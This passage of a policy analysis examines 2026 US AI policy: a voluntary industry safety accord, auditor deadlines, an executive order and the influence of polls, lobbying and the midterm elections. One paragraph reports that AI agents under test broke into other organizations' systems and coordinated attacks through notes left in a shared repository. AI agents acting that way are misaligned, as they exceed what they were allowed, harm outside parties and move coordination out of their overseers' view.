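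The administration considered at least one other approach. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order for a self-regulatory organization of leading AI companies. American stockbrokers already have such a body, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. An AI version with similar powers would have been stricter than the accord but would still have left much of the regulation to the industry.

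On December 3, task force officials met the signatories and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives the White House's wording.

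*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the pledges are still voluntary and that nothing sets a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The published commitments leave each company to write its own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its rules without judging whether the rules are any good.

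### Whether public opinion caused any of this

The June poll could have influenced what the government did later, but it cannot have caused the first interventions. The Commerce Department acted the day after AIPI finished its interviews, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 three days before the 68% figure appeared in USA TODAY.

Public opinion more broadly is also a poor explanation for the sudden change in policy in the spring. Most voters had wanted more caution on AI since at least 2023, but Trump still repealed Biden's order in January 2025. Opinion also barely moved between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026.

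The capabilities of the models explain the White House's order much better than the polls do. The White House was drafting the order within a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the order covered only cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos had made obvious. If officials had been following the polls, they would probably have included other dangers that worried voters, such as biological weapons and loss of human control. Axios argued in May that AI had crossed a threshold that no administration could ignore, even one committed to leaving the industry alone.

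Security incidents had more to do with the accord. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. The most serious case was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI researchers later traced it to early May, when agents struggling with a security test began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The agents then used the repository to share partial methods of attack and divide up the work. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach. The promise that models will not hack systems in unintended ways seems to be a response to these events.

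Lobbying influenced how demanding the rules were more than whether there were any. It delayed the June order by less than two weeks, but the order gave the government only a third of the review time in the earlier draft. Political donations may have helped companies get officials to listen. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

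But the industry was divided. OpenAI supported the May draft while Musk and Zuckerberg opposed it, and its September call for mandatory rules put it closer to most voters than to the president. Self-interest could explain such a position, since a company that has waited for the White House's permission might well prefer a published rule, particularly one that its competitors would also have to follow. Trump's supporters and his business allies also disagreed in May. Although the billionaires got the delay they wanted, Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) noted that much of the MAGA movement favored regulating AI.

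Public opinion probably had its largest effect on the September accord, or at least on its presentation. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and local opposition to data centers had become a problem for Republicans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump took reporters' questions for about half an hour on the White House driveway, with the executives lined up behind him, and described the agreement as "a form of protection". That would make sense if he wanted voters to see him acting on AI.

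The summer's review process was much less visible. Politicians who adopt a policy because it is popular usually want credit for it, so the secrecy suggests that the framework was mainly a response to security officials and companies. Trump may also have had political reasons to keep quiet, since he had promised to free the industry from such controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, still praised his removal of Biden's "overreaching" AI policies.

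The same events may also have changed both public opinion and policy. A report of an AI agent breaking into a company could alarm both voters and officials, and opinion and policy would then shift together even if neither had influenced the other.

### Why a majority may not move policy

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined 357 significant changes in Americans' policy preferences between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy was most likely to match opinion when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. On AI, the majority has lasted, but there has been no comparably large shift in opinion.

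*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. Proposals with narrow majority support became policy about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support about 43% of the time. Among AIPI's respondents who gave an opinion, 77% supported formal review. At the rates in the study, formal review would have a somewhat less than even chance of adoption within a few years, though policy on a fast-moving technology may not follow an average from the 1980s and 1990s.

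Gilens and Page also concluded that ordinary citizens had almost no independent influence once they accounted for the wealthy and organized interests. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most policies, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion counted. Whichever side is right, popular proposals have a low success rate, mostly because federal law is hard to change. A bill has to pass both houses and get the president's signature, and 41 senators can usually stop it. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to expand the checks got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

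The gun vote also shows that how many people hold an opinion is different from how much they care about it. Opponents of gun control were often more willing than supporters to vote on that issue alone, so senators had more to fear from them. In question 15, AIPI asked people which approach they preferred, but not whether they would vote against a politician who disagreed. Verasight's results suggest that many people have no firm view on some AI questions. Many voters who want safety review may therefore care more about prices or health care when they choose a candidate.

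In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on technical questions that attract little public attention and loses much of that power when the questions become prominent. The length of a review window is such a question. Few voters would have noticed the change from 90 days to 30, while the companies had a strong incentive to fight for it. Keeping the framework private made quiet bargaining easier, since publishing it would have given opponents and journalists something to argue about.

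### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3, which were the first real test of how much AI mattered to voters. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the view that most people who favor oversight do not yet choose candidates because of it.

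Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favoring AI safety did well. This could matter even if the issue of AI decided few races. A member of Congress who privately favors review may keep quiet for fear that the industry will pay for a campaign against them, and a run of failures makes that threat less frightening. However, the results don't clearly show how much influence the groups had, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. A group's record therefore depends heavily on which candidates it backed, and some of the safety groups' winners would have won without them.

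*Dynamic Representation* (1995), by James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson, describes two ways elections can change policy. Voters can replace politicians, or politicians who fear being replaced can change their positions first. The accord may be a weak example of politicians changing their positions before an election. The new Congress is a clearer example of replacement. But people who voted for Democrats because of the economy or their dislike of Trump may get stricter AI laws even though AI had little to do with their vote.

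By early December, members of Congress had published the SAFE AI proposal and introduced the MONITOR Act, both of which would let the government stop a model's release. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Democrats cannot reach two-thirds alone, so if Trump keeps opposing a law, an override would need Republican votes. Republican voters in AIPI's poll chose safety review by 64% to 24%.
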